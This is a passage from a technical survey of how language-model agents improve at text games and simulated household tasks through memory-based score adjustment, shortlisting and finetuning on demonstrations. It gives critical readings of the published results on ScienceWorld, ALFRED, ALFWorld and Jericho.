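### Learning from earlier episodes

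An agent that plays the same task repeatedly can keep a record of what worked and use it to adjust the frozen model's scores. JitRL, short for just-in-time reinforcement learning, is a simple version. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store each past situation with the action taken and the reward that followed. At each new step, the program retrieves similar situations and changes the score *z*(*a*) of each proposed action to

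*z*′(*a*) = *z*(*a*) + *β* × (*Q*(*a*) − *V*)

*Q*(*a*) is the average reward that followed action *a* in those situations, and *V* is the average reward over all the actions taken in them. The constant *β* sets how much weight experience gets. Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment is optimal when the goal is to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities.

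One of their examples comes from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The agent has to find customer reviews, and the model scores the "Catalog" menu at 0.90 and "Marketing" at 0.70. This site keeps its reviews under "Marketing", and after a few attempts the adjusted scores are 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing". The agent learned this idiosyncrasy of the site without any change to the model.

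Li and colleagues also put the same retrieved records into the prompt instead of adjusting the scores. On two of the websites, the agent succeeded in 48.4% and 54.6% of attempts with the records in the prompt, compared with 52.3% and 57.6% with adjusted scores.

In Zork I, JitRL with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 53.0 points over 50 episodes, against 8.5 for the same model without memory. Qwen3-32B finetuned on the game by reinforcement learning averaged 16.2, but because the two methods used different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the method. JitRL only re-ranks actions that the frozen model generates, so it can't choose an action that the model never generates.

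Another weakness is that an agent earning the same ten points in every episode keeps giving credit to the actions behind them, which can stop it from looking for more. To address this, the EARN system from *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tracks a "progress frontier", the highest score the agent has reached at least twice in its last five episodes. If those scores were 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12, the frontier is 12. The frontier never goes down, even if later scores are lower.

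After every five episodes, EARN takes the best one and gives credit to the actions that led up to each increase in score. If the increase went beyond the frontier, the credits rise from just over 0.5 for the earliest action to 1 for the action that scored. If it only repeated earlier progress, the scoring action gets 0.02. EARN also gives separate credits after every episode so that it learns from the attempts it didn't select, but these credits count for less when it combines the two kinds.

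When the agent has to act, a frozen model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, proposes five actions and divides 100 points of confidence among them. Dividing by 100 gives each action a starting probability *p*(*a*). The program combines the stored credits for each action and standardizes them, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, to get *c*(*a*). The new probability is

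*p*′(*a*) = *p*(*a*) × exp(*β* *c*(*a*)) / (sum of the same product over all proposed actions)

with *β* set to 0.75. Take three actions to keep the arithmetic short. The model gives "open trapdoor" 0.5, "take lantern" 0.3 and "go east" 0.2, and only the lantern's credit is above the others. If the combined credits are 0, 1 and 0, the standardized values are −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. The exponentials are 0.59, 2.89 and 0.59, and the new probabilities are 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. In a recorded case from the game *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* (ZTUU), the adjustment raised the probability of going north from 0.600 to 0.763.

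Standardizing limits how much experience can change the model's probabilities. With five actions, the adjustment can change the ratio between any two probabilities by a factor of at most about 11, so an action that starts at 1% can't overtake one that starts at 60%, however well it has done before. Standardizing also removes the size of the credits, so the reduced credit for repeated progress only matters when another proposed action has earned more.

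Sun and colleagues tested EARN on five Jericho games with budgets of 30 episodes of up to 30 steps, 50 episodes of up to 50, and 70 episodes of up to 70. The largest budget allows at most 4,900 steps, while the agents that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld took 800,000. The table gives EARN's average score over the last four episodes and, in brackets, the best result among five other methods that learn from experience, including JitRL. All the methods used the same frozen model.

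| Game | 30 × 30 | 50 × 50 | 70 × 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHome | 19.3 (19.0) | 23.0 (15.0) | 64.0 (51.5) |
| Detective | 190.0 (172.5) | 340.0 (310.0) | 320.0 (315.0) |
| Zork I | 47.5 (42.3) | 54.0 (47.5) | 59.0 (42.0) |
| Zork III | 4.0 (2.5) | 5.0 (3.0) | 5.0 (3.0) |
| ZTUU | 20.8 (6.3) | 27.0 (8.8) | 19.5 (20.0) |

EARN did best in 14 of the 15 settings, but the adjusted probabilities explain only part of that. The table's scores come from the last four episodes, in which the agent replays the best sequence of actions it has stored, as long as each situation matches the recorded one and the action is available. On average, 79% to 86% of its actions in those episodes came from the stored sequence. When Sun and colleagues switched off replay at the smallest budget, EARN scored 12.0 on ZTUU instead of 20.8, and its Zork III score dropped by one point to 3.0. Both scores were still higher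 than the best competing method's, so the adjusted probabilities helped too.

In ScienceWorld, each episode changed the objects or materials, which makes a stored sequence harder to reuse. EARN clearly beat the other methods on the two electrical conductivity tasks. After ten episodes, it scored 87.3 with known materials and 82.0 with unknown substances, while the best competitor scored 47.5 and 60.0. On the other three tasks, it tied with another method in eight of nine settings and lost in one. More practice didn't reliably help, as the two conductivity scores were 75.0 and 60.5 with 30 episodes. Each figure averages only four episodes, though, so some of the drop may be chance.

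## Finetuning a small ranking model for ScienceWorld

The methods so far adjust a frozen model's scores. Golchha and colleagues instead finetuned a small language model, the Guide, on solved ScienceWorld tasks and used it to shortlist valid actions. A separate reinforcement learning agent, the Explorer, usually chooses from that shortlist.

### How the two models share the work

The Guide is BERT-base, a model with about 110 million weights. It scores every valid action against the task description. With probability ε (epsilon), the Explorer chooses from the full list of about 2,000 valid actions. Otherwise it chooses from the 50 that scored highest.

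ε is the probability that the Explorer chooses from the full list of commands instead of the Guide's shortened list. The Explorer follows its own policy either way, whereas in many reinforcement learning systems ε is the chance that the agent ignores what it has learned and acts at random. If ε stayed at 0, the Explorer could never try a command that the Guide had wrongly cut. Golchha and colleagues fixed ε at 0.1 in one version, so the Explorer saw the full list about one step in ten. In the other, ε rose from 0 to 1 during training, so the Guide's influence faded as the Explorer learned.

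A shortlist makes early exploration far easier. An agent that makes 100 random picks has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding three particular commands in the right order without a shortlist, and about a 1 in 3 chance with a shortlist of 50 commands that includes those three.

The Explorer is a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), the agent that scored highest in Wang and colleagues' original ScienceWorld tests. Small recurrent networks turn the game's last reply, the inventory, the description of the room and a candidate command into vectors. A final layer combines these into *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent gives command *a* in situation *s*. During training the Explorer draws commands at random, favouring those with high estimates, and at test time it takes the highest. It learns from the gap between each estimate and what happened next:

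δ = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the new situation, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. As a made-up example, suppose the estimate was 0.2, the reward is 0.1, the best estimate in the new situation is 0.3, and *γ* is 0.9. Then δ is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.17, so training raises the estimate.

Golchha and colleagues take the maximum over every valid command in the new situation, including the ones the Guide would cut. The Explorer seldom tries those commands, so its estimates for them are mostly guesses, and any that are too high also raise the estimate for the preceding command. Golchha and colleagues don't report whether taking the maximum over the shortlist would work better.

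### The contrastive loss

The Guide learns by contrastive learning, which pulls matching texts together in a vector space and pushes mismatched ones apart. Golchha and colleagues used a method called SimCSE, which researchers developed for sentence embeddings. The Guide *g* turns the task description *τ* and a command *a* into vectors, and the score is

*s*(*τ*, *a*) = *g*(*τ*) · *g*(*a*) / *λ*

where *λ*, the temperature, is a constant that magnifies differences when it is small. For a command *a*⁺ from a recorded solution and a set of wrong commands *a*⁻, the loss is

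loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*τ*, *a*⁺)) / (exp(*s*(*τ*, *a*⁺)) + sum of exp(*s*(*τ*, *a*⁻)) over the wrong commands) ]

The fraction is a softmax share, calculated the same way as the percentages from Tan and colleagues' log-probabilities. The loss is near zero when the right command has nearly all of the share and grows as the wrong commands' share increases.

This example uses the fork task with invented numbers and a temperature of 0.1. The description has a dot product of 0.8 with "pick up metal fork", 0.6 with "pick up metal pot" and 0.2 with "eat apple". Dividing by the temperature gives scores of 8, 6 and 2, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 7. The right command has 88% of the total, so the loss is 0.13. If the fork and pot commands had each other's dot products, the right command would have 12% and the loss would be 2.13.

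Training pushes each wrong command's score down in proportion to its share. The pot has 12% and the apple 0.2%, so the pot's score is pushed down about 55 times as strongly. An obviously wrong command teaches the model almost nothing, so the training data needs plausible wrong commands, called hard negatives.

### The training data

ScienceWorld comes with 30 scripts that solve its tasks, one for each task type. Golchha and colleagues built 214,535 triples from the scripts' solutions to 3,442 training variations. Each triple contains a task description, a command from the solution and a hard negative.

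That number is close to the 211,092 examples that Wang and colleagues drew from solved tasks to train a model to predict the next command. The difference is 3,443, almost exactly one per variation. This would make sense if the Guide learned from every recorded step, while the next-command model skipped the first step of each solution, which has no previous command to use as input. The Guide was therefore probably trained on about as much demonstration data as the models it is meant to improve on, but in a simpler form.

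Golchha and colleagues found hard negatives by replaying the solutions to 10 random training variations of each task type and collecting every command that was valid at any step. A hard negative for the fork task is therefore a command an agent could have given while doing that kind of task, which is the kind of command the Guide has to reject in use.

The pool must contain some correct commands, because the solution's own commands were valid too, and Golchha and colleagues describe no step that removes them. SimCSE can also mislabel commands because, besides each triple's own wrong command, it uses the commands of the other triples in the batch (the group the model processes together) as wrong answers. With a batch of 128, each description has one right command and 255 that count as wrong. If triples were spread evenly over the 30 task types, about four of the others would come from the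 same type, and their right commands might be right for this task as well. "Look around" is useful almost everywhere, but the loss would often count it as wrong.

In theory, a model that minimised this loss perfectly would give each command the score

*s*(*τ*, *a*) = log( P⁺(*a* | *τ*) / P⁻(*a*) ) + constant

where P⁺(*a* | *τ*) is how often the command appears as a right answer for the task and P⁻(*a*) is how often it appears among the wrong ones. A command that is 20 times as common among the right answers would score 3.0 above one that is equally common in both. The loss therefore trains the Guide to estimate relative frequencies in the scripts' solutions, and the language model's contribution is to extend those estimates to commands and descriptions it has not seen.

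### Why the Guide reads only the task

Golchha and colleagues considered 3,442 solutions a small amount of data and saw overfitting as the main problem with learning from demonstrations. To guard against it, they left the agent's situation out of the Guide's input, so the Guide can't memorise which command followed which room description. They also trained one Guide for all 30 task types, although the Explorer learns a separate policy for each.

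As a result, a command's score stays the same throughout a task, and the shortlist changes only when the list of valid actions does. A program could score each command once per task and reuse the score, which would take much less computation than running a language model on 2,000 commands at every step.

Golchha and colleagues also tried a larger model, the encoder half of Macaw, which has 770 million weights and had already been trained on science questions. After finetuning, it didn't shorten the lists as well as BERT-base. They call the experiment rudimentary and give no scores for it. They suggest that there may have been too little data to train so many weights, and that the smaller batches needed to fit the model on the same 16-gigabyte graphics card supplied too few wrong commands. A batch of 16, for example, would give each description 31 wrong commands instead of 255. The experiment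 is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger model would need finetuning, or how well it would rank with enough memory.

### How well the Guide ranks

Golchha and colleagues tested the ranking on five validation variations of each task type. They measured how often the shortlist contained the useful commands, counting a command as useful if it appeared anywhere in the recorded solution and was valid at that moment:

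recall = (useful commands on the shortlist) / (all useful commands)

Average precision also measures the order. Each useful command gets a score, which is the fraction of commands up to and including its rank that are useful, and average precision is the mean of these scores. If the useful commands are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, the scores are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.81.

The baselines were two lists made by counting, without a language model. One contains the 50 commands that appear most often in the training solutions to all tasks, and the other contains the 50 that appear most often in the solutions to the task type in question.

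| Method | Commands kept | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 commonest commands, all tasks | 50 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 50 commonest commands, same task type | 50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Guide | 50 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Guide | 20 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Guide | 10 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The Guide's average precision is only 0.02 higher than that of the list for the same task type, and even this small lead may overstate the Guide's advantage. Golchha and colleagues describe the list as a set, so all its commands rank equally. Average precision depends on the order of the commands, so sorting the list by frequency might have raised its score.

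The Guide has clearly higher recall than the list. It misses 1% of the useful commands, while the list misses 10%, and the Guide's recall with 20 commands is higher than the list's with 50. Recall also matters more for a filter, because the Explorer can learn to ignore a useless command but can rarely use one that isn't on the shortlist. The Guide's advantage probably comes from new objects. Wang and colleagues included substances, animals and plants in the validation and test sets that don't occur in the training variations. A count can't include a command that names a substance missing from the training data, whereas a language model can match it to similar commands.

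Golchha and colleagues also measured the rank of the exact command the script gave next. The rank averaged 7.4, with a standard deviation of 16.2, so the command was usually near the top of the list but occasionally far down. As a share of the list, the rank averaged 1.8%, but 7.4 out of 2,000 is 0.4%, so some lists must have been much shorter than 2,000, which left the Guide less to remove.

The average of one divided by the recorded command's rank was 0.31, so that command came first on at most 31% of steps. The standard deviation printed beside this figure, 2.3, must be an error, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. An agent that always carried out the Guide's top command would depart from the recorded solution on more than two-thirds of steps. Some departures would do no harm, but the Guide is plainly better as a filter than as a policy.

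The paper prints two example shortlists. In the change-of-state task where the Guide left out "focus on soap in kitchen", it found eight of the ten useful commands. The other one it missed also names the soap, which the agent has to move into the metal pot. The printed list has 26 commands, so a shortlist of 50 might have included both. The eight it found are common to most change-of-state tasks, such as picking up the thermometer and turning on the stove.

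In a friction task, where the agent has to compare blocks sliding down two inclined planes, the Guide selected all eight useful commands. But Golchha and colleagues' list for this task also includes many commands for connecting wires and light bulbs. The Guide hadn't learned to rule these out, although the system was originally meant to rule out irrelevant objects. The Guide also kept the commands for focusing on either plane. Only one of those gives the right answer, and the Explorer has to work out which from the experiment.

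### What the shortlist did for the agent

Golchha and colleagues compared their system with scores published by Wang and colleagues. In the table below, behaviour cloning means training a model to predict the next command in a demonstration. The decision transformer is trained the same way but also takes as input the total reward from the rest of the demonstration. At test time, both models generate 16 commands and execute the highest-ranked valid one. CALM is Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 system, finetuned here on the same demonstrations. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the 30 tasks.

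| Agent | Uses the list of valid actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN with the Guide, ε fixed at 0.1 | Yes | 0.23 |
| DRRN with the Guide, ε rising to 1 | Yes | 0.20 |
| DRRN alone | Yes | 0.17 |
| Behaviour cloning, 770 million weights | Yes | 0.17 |
| Decision transformer, 770 million weights | Yes | 0.15 |
| Behaviour cloning, 11 billion weights | Yes | 0.08 |
| Decision transformer, 11 billion weights | Yes | 0.08 |
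| CALM | No | 0.05 |

The Guide raised the DRRN's score by 35%. Golchha and colleagues also stress that their system beat much more complex ones, but the scores they quote for behaviour cloning and the decision transformer, both 0.08, come from models with 11 billion weights. Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that models with 770 million weights did about twice as well, though they could not rule out that the larger models did worse because of unsuitable training settings. Golchha and colleagues' system still beats the smaller models, by 0.06 and 0.08.

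CALM is the method most similar to the Guide, since both make shortlists for a reinforcement learning agent after training on solutions from the same scripts. CALM has to write its commands, and Wang and colleagues found that few of them were valid, whereas the Guide only ranks commands from the simulator's list of valid actions. Much of the difference between CALM's score of 0.05 and the Guide's 0.23 therefore comes from that list, which also raises the DRRN's score to 0.17 on its own.

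Golchha and colleagues write that their system improved on the DRRN in 18 of the 30 tasks. Their table shows 21 improvements when the better of the two versions is used for each task. The version with ε fixed at 0.1, which has the headline average, did better on 16 tasks, equally well on 6 and worse on 8. Five of its 16 improvements were 0.01 or less.

Most of the gain comes from a few tasks:

| Task | DRRN alone | Guide, ε fixed | Guide, ε rising |
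|---|---|---|---|
| Find a plant | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Find a living thing | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Find the longest-lived animal | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Find an animal | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Find the shortest-lived animal | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Test an unknown substance's conductivity | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Boil a substance | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Freeze a substance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

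The top three rows account for about 70% of the fixed version's total improvement. On the other 27 tasks, the average gain is about 0.02. The tasks that improved most are short searches in which the agent has to find something and focus on it. Boiling and freezing stayed close to zero even though the Guide selects the stove and the thermometer, presumably because a shortlist doesn't help much when the hard part is doing a long series of steps in the right order.

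The two versions also disagree in a way that looks partly like chance. Finding a plant and finding an animal are nearly the same task, but of the two, the fixed version improved only on finding a plant and the rising version only on finding an animal. Wang and colleagues averaged the DRRN over five runs, and four-fifths of the standard deviations between runs were below 0.05. Golchha and colleagues give no spread for their own scores, and they copied the DRRN's scores rather than rerunning it. A rise of 0.48 is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences could be due to chance in a single run.

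The rising version did worse, which goes against the idea that the Explorer would outgrow the Guide. Golchha and colleagues explain that the shortlist almost always contains the right command, so the agent gains little from the full list.

### Whether ScienceWorld's peculiarities made finetuning necessary

Golchha and colleagues say they "observed" that finetuning helped because of ScienceWorld's idiosyncrasies. This suggests they may have tested a Guide without finetuning, but they published no results from one.

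Plain BERT would be a poor control because it was trained to fill in missing words, not to embed a goal close to the commands that achieve it. If it ranked badly, the cause could be that it wasn't trained to produce useful embeddings of any kind. A fairer control is an embedding model trained contrastively on ordinary text, such as the Sentence-BERT model in SwiftSage's tests. The gap between that model and the Guide would measure how much the ScienceWorld data helps.

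Even that comparison would favour the Guide. The measures count a command as useful only if it appears in the script, and Wang and colleagues wrote one standard solution for each task. The script boils water on a stove, although an agent could also use a campfire. An off-the-shelf model that ranked the campfire highly would score lower. Finetuning trains the Guide to follow the particular choices made in the scripts, which the simulator's rules don't require.

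The counting baseline's strength supports this reading. A list made only by counting commands includes 90% of the useful ones, because the scripts solve every variation of a task in much the same way. The demonstrations clearly contain information that helps with ranking, but this doesn't show that a language model has to learn it through finetuning. Golchha and colleagues could have given the Explorer this list as its shortlist with little extra work, but they don't report doing so. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.17 to 0.23 needed the Guide.

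They also attribute part of the adaptation to the Explorer, saying their system beat behaviour cloning because its reinforcement learning agent can adjust to "the peculiarities of the environment". If the Explorer learns the strange rules from reward, the Guide may only need to identify roughly which objects and actions belong to a task, which an off-the-shelf model is more likely to do well.

### Evidence from ranking tools

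The missing comparison exists for a related problem, in which a model picks software tools for a request. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 7,615 requests and about 43,000 tools, such as a web service that finds grocery stores. They tested off-the-shelf rankers and then finetuned some of them. Their measure, nDCG@10, is 100 when the right tools fill the top places and falls as those tools rank lower or drop out of the top ten.

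| Ranker | Request only | Request and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| COLT, trained on a narrower set of tools | 19.3 | 26.8 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B, an embedding model | 29.0 | 46.0 |
| NV-Embed-v1, an embedding model | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma, which reorders NV-Embed-v1's results | 35.5 | 47.5 |

GPT-4o wrote the instructions, which describe the kind of tool to look for, after seeing the right answers, so the scores in the right-hand column are too high for every ranker. Given only the requests, even the best embedding model found fewer than half of the right tools in its top ten. Reordering NV-Embed-v1's results with GPT-3.5 lowered the score to about 30, though a current model might do better.

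The size and variety of the collection explain part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues let each ranker search only the tools from the request's own source, NV-Embed-v1's score on the requests alone rose from 33.8 to 59.7. A ScienceWorld list of 2,000 commands is far shorter than the 43,000-tool collection, so the low scores don't carry over directly.

Shi and colleagues think the rankers struggle partly because requests and tools share few words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap is 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a standard collection of web searches. ScienceWorld has the same problem, for example with the commands for connecting wires.

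They then finetuned embedding models on more than 200,000 requests, using a loss of the same form as the Guide's. The wrong answers for each request were a different kind of hard negative: tools that NV-Embed-v1 had mistakenly ranked highly. Finetuning improved every model's rankings. Agents that used the improved rankings completed 10% to 20% more tasks, according to their summary. The untrained rankings had lowered agents' success rates. On one set of tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded 50.6% of the time with tools that an off-the-shelf model had found, and 62.0% of the time with tools that the test's makers had picked.

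These results weaken the idea that finetuning helped the Guide by teaching it ScienceWorld's idiosyncrasies, because finetuning also helped with tens of thousands of ordinary tools that have no strange physics and no command like "focus on". The models apparently needed practice at matching a goal to a way of achieving it, and the Guide may have gained from the same practice. However, the training requests came from three sources that also supply part of the test, so some of the improvement may reflect how those sources word their requests and describe their tools.

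The benefits of such training can be narrow. COLT was trained specifically to find tools, but on the larger and more varied collection it ranked below BM25, which has no training. Golchha and colleagues trained and tested the Guide on a single simulator, so its 0.99 recall may not hold for another set of commands.

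## Finetuning on demonstrations and synthetic mistakes

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024) made the before-and-after comparison that Golchha and colleagues left out. In *LoTa-Bench*, they measured how often a household planner succeeded with worked examples in its prompt, then finetuned some of its models with LoRA and measured again.

### One planner, few-shot and finetuned

The planner receives an instruction, such as "Place a cold potato on the table", and chooses one skill at a time from a fixed list. The prompt contains a short introduction, some worked examples, the instruction and the skills chosen so far. The planner uses the language model's probabilities to choose the next skill, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this until it chooses "done". A simulator then carries out the plan and checks whether the home has reached the goal state.

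The prompt doesn't describe the room, and in the basic version it doesn't indicate whether a skill failed. The planner can still output "find a potato" because Choi and colleagues assume the robot knows where everything is.

The main test uses 208 of ALFRED's household chores. The list has 214 skills, one for each combination of action and object in the training set's correct plans. The prompt has six worked examples, one for each type of chore. Choi and colleagues left out a seventh type, moving two objects of the same kind, because the planner can't tell identical objects apart.

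The other test, WAH-NL, has 100 tasks in VirtualHome, such as putting four named foods in the fridge. It offers about 352 skills per home and uses five worked examples. Its score is the average share of subgoals completed, so a half-finished task earns partial credit.

Choi and colleagues chose skills by greedy constrained decoding, which can miss the most probable skill. On WAH-NL, with a six-billion-parameter model, scoring every skill took 1,649 minutes and reached 21.65%, while greedy decoding took 87 minutes and reached 24.80%. The decoding tool also handles token boundaries differently, which may have raised its score.

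Larger models generally did better, with exceptions such as GPT-J (6 billion weights) beating GPT-NeoX (20 billion). GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored highest in the basic setup, with 21.36% on ALFRED and 40.82% on WAH-NL. Models with extra training in following instructions or chatting did no better than the versions without it.

GPT-4 scored 40.38% on ALFRED but only 34.17% on WAH-NL. The program couldn't constrain GPT-4's tokens through OpenAI's interface, so GPT-4 read the list of skills in its prompt and wrote the whole plan at once. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with GPT-3's.

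### What the few-shot planner got wrong

Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-3's 162 failures on ALFRED by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 51 | Taking a pan instead of a pot |
| Wrong action | 46 | Picking up a tomato that needs slicing |
| No view of the room | 21 | Reaching for something in a closed drawer |
| Ambiguous or incorrect instruction | 19 | Calling a cup a glass |
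| Physical limits | 15 | Putting an object on a table that is already full |
| Misunderstood instruction | 10 | Confusing a desk lamp with a floor lamp |

The worked examples suggest that the simulator's labels cause some of the failures in which the planner chooses the wrong object. In the printed prompt, the plan for "Put a spoon in the sink" fetches a ladle, the plan for putting a pan on the table moves a pot, and the plan for sliced cabbage cuts up a lettuce. The people who wrote the instructions evidently used their own names for objects, and a planner that can't see the room can't know that the simulator labels the spoon a ladle. Choi and colleagues don't say how many of the 51 failures had this cause.

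The recorded plans also contain steps that general knowledge wouldn't suggest. To chill a potato, the robot puts it in the fridge, closes the door, opens it again and takes the potato straight out. In the cabbage task, the robot leaves the knife in the fridge because it can hold only one object. The worked examples show the model such steps, giving it a chance to copy them.

With a 13-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model, success on ALFRED mostly rose as the number of examples increased from 0 to 30. Different random sets of 12 examples gave success rates between 9.62% and 17.79%, so a gap of a few points between two few-shot systems may come only from their prompts.

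Choosing examples similar to the new instruction worked better than choosing them at random. On WAH-NL, Choi and colleagues used Sentence-BERT embeddings to find the training instructions closest to each new one, and this was the best strategy at every model size they tested. With it, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached 43.25%, more than GPT-3 had scored with random examples.

They also tried telling the planner when a skill failed and why, with messages such as "Apple is not visible because it is in fridge". The number of completed ALFRED tasks rose from 45 to 50 with a 70-billion-weight model and fell from 44 to 37 with the 13-billion-weight model. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the messages relied on the simulator's full record of where objects were.

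### How much finetuning added, and where it stopped

Choi and colleagues finetuned three LLaMA models for five passes over 17,468 examples, each pairing an ALFRED instruction with its correct plan. The finetuned planners had no examples in their prompts, except in the last column of this table, where they had five. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on ALFRED and of subgoals completed on WAH-NL.

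| LLaMA model | ALFRED, few-shot | ALFRED, finetuned on ALFRED | WAH-NL, few-shot | WAH-NL, finetuned on ALFRED | WAH-NL, finetuned on WAH-NL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 5.8 | 32.2 | 28.7 | 3.7 | 21.4 |
| 13 billion weights | 12.5 | 42.8 | 23.7 | 2.3 | 29.5 |
| 30 billion weights | 13.7 | 57.7 | 32.2 | 10.4 | 33.8 |

Choi and colleagues describe the largest gain as a jump from 13.66% to 60.08%, but the first figure is for tasks in rooms that also occur in the training set, and the second is for tasks in new rooms. In the familiar rooms, the finetuned model scored 57.69%, so the gain is 44 points instead of 46. The planner receives no observations of the rooms, so new ones make little difference to its score.

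The results by type of chore cast some doubt on the claim that odd rules make finetuning necessary. Finetuning raised the 30-billion-weight model's successes from 6 to 26 on 39 cooling tasks, from 7 to 24 on 34 heating tasks, and from 4 to 28 on the 49 simplest tasks, such as moving a book from a desk to a sofa. The gains were 51, 50 and 49 percentage points. If the peculiar routines for the fridge and the microwave had been the main obstacle, finetuning should have helped less with simply moving things. Finetuning more likely taught the model something that all the chores share, such as which label the simulator uses for what people call a spoon, but the study doesn't test this.

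After finetuning on ALFRED, the 30-billion-weight model's score on WAH-NL, which uses a different household simulator, fell from 32.22% to 10.38%. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that procedural knowledge transfers badly between domains, but a difference in wording could also explain much of the drop. ALFRED plans use phrases like "find a potato, pick up the potato", while the WAH-NL prompt has "walk to pancake, grab pancake". WAH-NL tasks also involve several objects, and the finetuned model apparently had no examples in its prompt, while the few-shot model had five.

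Finetuning on WAH-NL itself helped little. That training set has 250 plans, about one seventieth as many as ALFRED's. The 30-billion-weight model gained 1.56 points, the 13-billion one gained 5.77, and the 7-billion one lost 7.34.

Adding examples to the prompt could even hurt a finetuned model. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on ALFRED scored 60.08% in new rooms without examples, but only 44.59% with six. Choi and colleagues have no explanation for the drop.

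### Training a model to imitate

This kind of finetuning is behaviour cloning, also called imitation learning. It adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the demonstrated action. For a demonstration with goal *g*, histories *h*₁ to *h*ₜ and correct actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, the loss is

loss = −[log P(*a*₁ | *g*, *h*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₜ | *g*, *h*ₜ)]

Each term in the imitation loss is the negative of the log-probability that a likelihood scorer uses to rank commands, so imitation directly raises the scores of the demonstrated commands. Suppose a model gives "activate" a probability of 0.01 and then "stove" 0.2. The command "activate stove" has a probability of 0.002 and adds 6.2 to the loss. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the command's probability becomes 0.72 and its loss falls to 0.33. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1,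 so "turn" and other ways of starting the same request become less likely as "activate" becomes more likely. A few demonstrations can thus correct the low scores that an off-the-shelf scorer gives to unfamiliar wording.

Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, measured how many demonstrations this takes in ALFWorld. They finetuned a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights, computing the loss only on action tokens, not the simulator's replies. The table gives the percentage of games completed, including games whose goals people had written in their own words.

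| Model | Demonstrations | Familiar rooms | New rooms | New rooms, goals in people's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42 | 47 | 40 | 22 |
| GPT-2 | 3,553 | 91 | 95 | 57 |
| Network without a pretrained language model | 3,553 | 10 | 9 | not reported |

GPT-2 finetuned on 42 demonstrations did far better than an older kind of network trained on all 3,553. Demonstrations therefore help a model much more if it has already been pretrained on language. The scores in the first row have a standard deviation of up to 9 points over five runs.

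The last column shows a limit like the one in LoTa-Bench. ALFWorld's goals follow a pattern, such as "put a hot apple in fridge". When people phrased the goals freely, the fully trained model's success rate in new rooms fell from 95% to 57%. The model had learned the simulator's phrasing of goals along with how to carry them out.

Demonstrations can also replace pretraining if there are enough of them. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained small models from scratch on recorded steps from a version of ALFWorld in which the agent must also decide when to ask about an ambiguous instruction. A model with 10 million weights completed 7.5% of tasks after training on 8,020 steps and 67.2% after training on the largest dataset. The results are erratic, since a model five times its size reached 41.0% on the same data.

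Without demonstrations, all but the strongest recent off-the-shelf models still struggle in ALFWorld. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the open model Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, wrote out its reasoning before each action and completed 20.1% of games. It completed 95.8% of the games that only require moving one object, but none that require cleaning, heating, cooling or examining one. This suggests that the model didn't know how to use the commands for those actions, such as "clean egg with sinkbasin". Qwen3.5-9B, in the same table, completed 14.9% of games, and its failures were spread more evenly across the game types.

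A larger model narrows the gap but does not close it. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights completed 61% of games with the same reasoning method, including 96% of the simple ones and 38% of the cooling ones. The paper's planner, which supplies graph information, raised the model's completion rate to 97%. Demonstrations are therefore not the only way to close the gap, although Micheli and Fleuret's model reached 95% with less than one six-hundredth as many weights.

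A model finetuned on demonstrations can still produce commands that the environment rejects when it writes them itself. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that, in the ALFWorld runs behind its main results, 11.8% of turns by agents finetuned on a stronger model's demonstrations contained a well-formed command that the simulator rejected.

### Learning from people who play other games

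A model can also imitate play from a whole genre rather than one simulator. Yao and colleagues trained CALM, their GPT-2 system, on logs from a group that plays text adventures together. After removing every game they planned to test on, they had about 174,000 training examples. Each example contains the last two observations and the command between them, followed by the player's next command. The players were experienced but often new to the game, and they made mistakes.

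A reinforcement learning agent chooses among CALM's 30 proposed commands, so the list just needs to include a good one. CALM's top guess matched the human player's command only about 16% of the time.

Yao and colleagues took parts of the system away to see what mattered. Scores are average percentages of the available points over 28 games.

| Version of CALM | Score |
|---|---|
| Full version | 9.4 |
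| Half of the transcripts | 8.4 |
| A fifth of the transcripts | 8.1 |
| No pretraining on ordinary text | 6.8 |
| 10 proposals instead of 30 | 5.6 |
| Trained also on transcripts of some test games | 10.9 |

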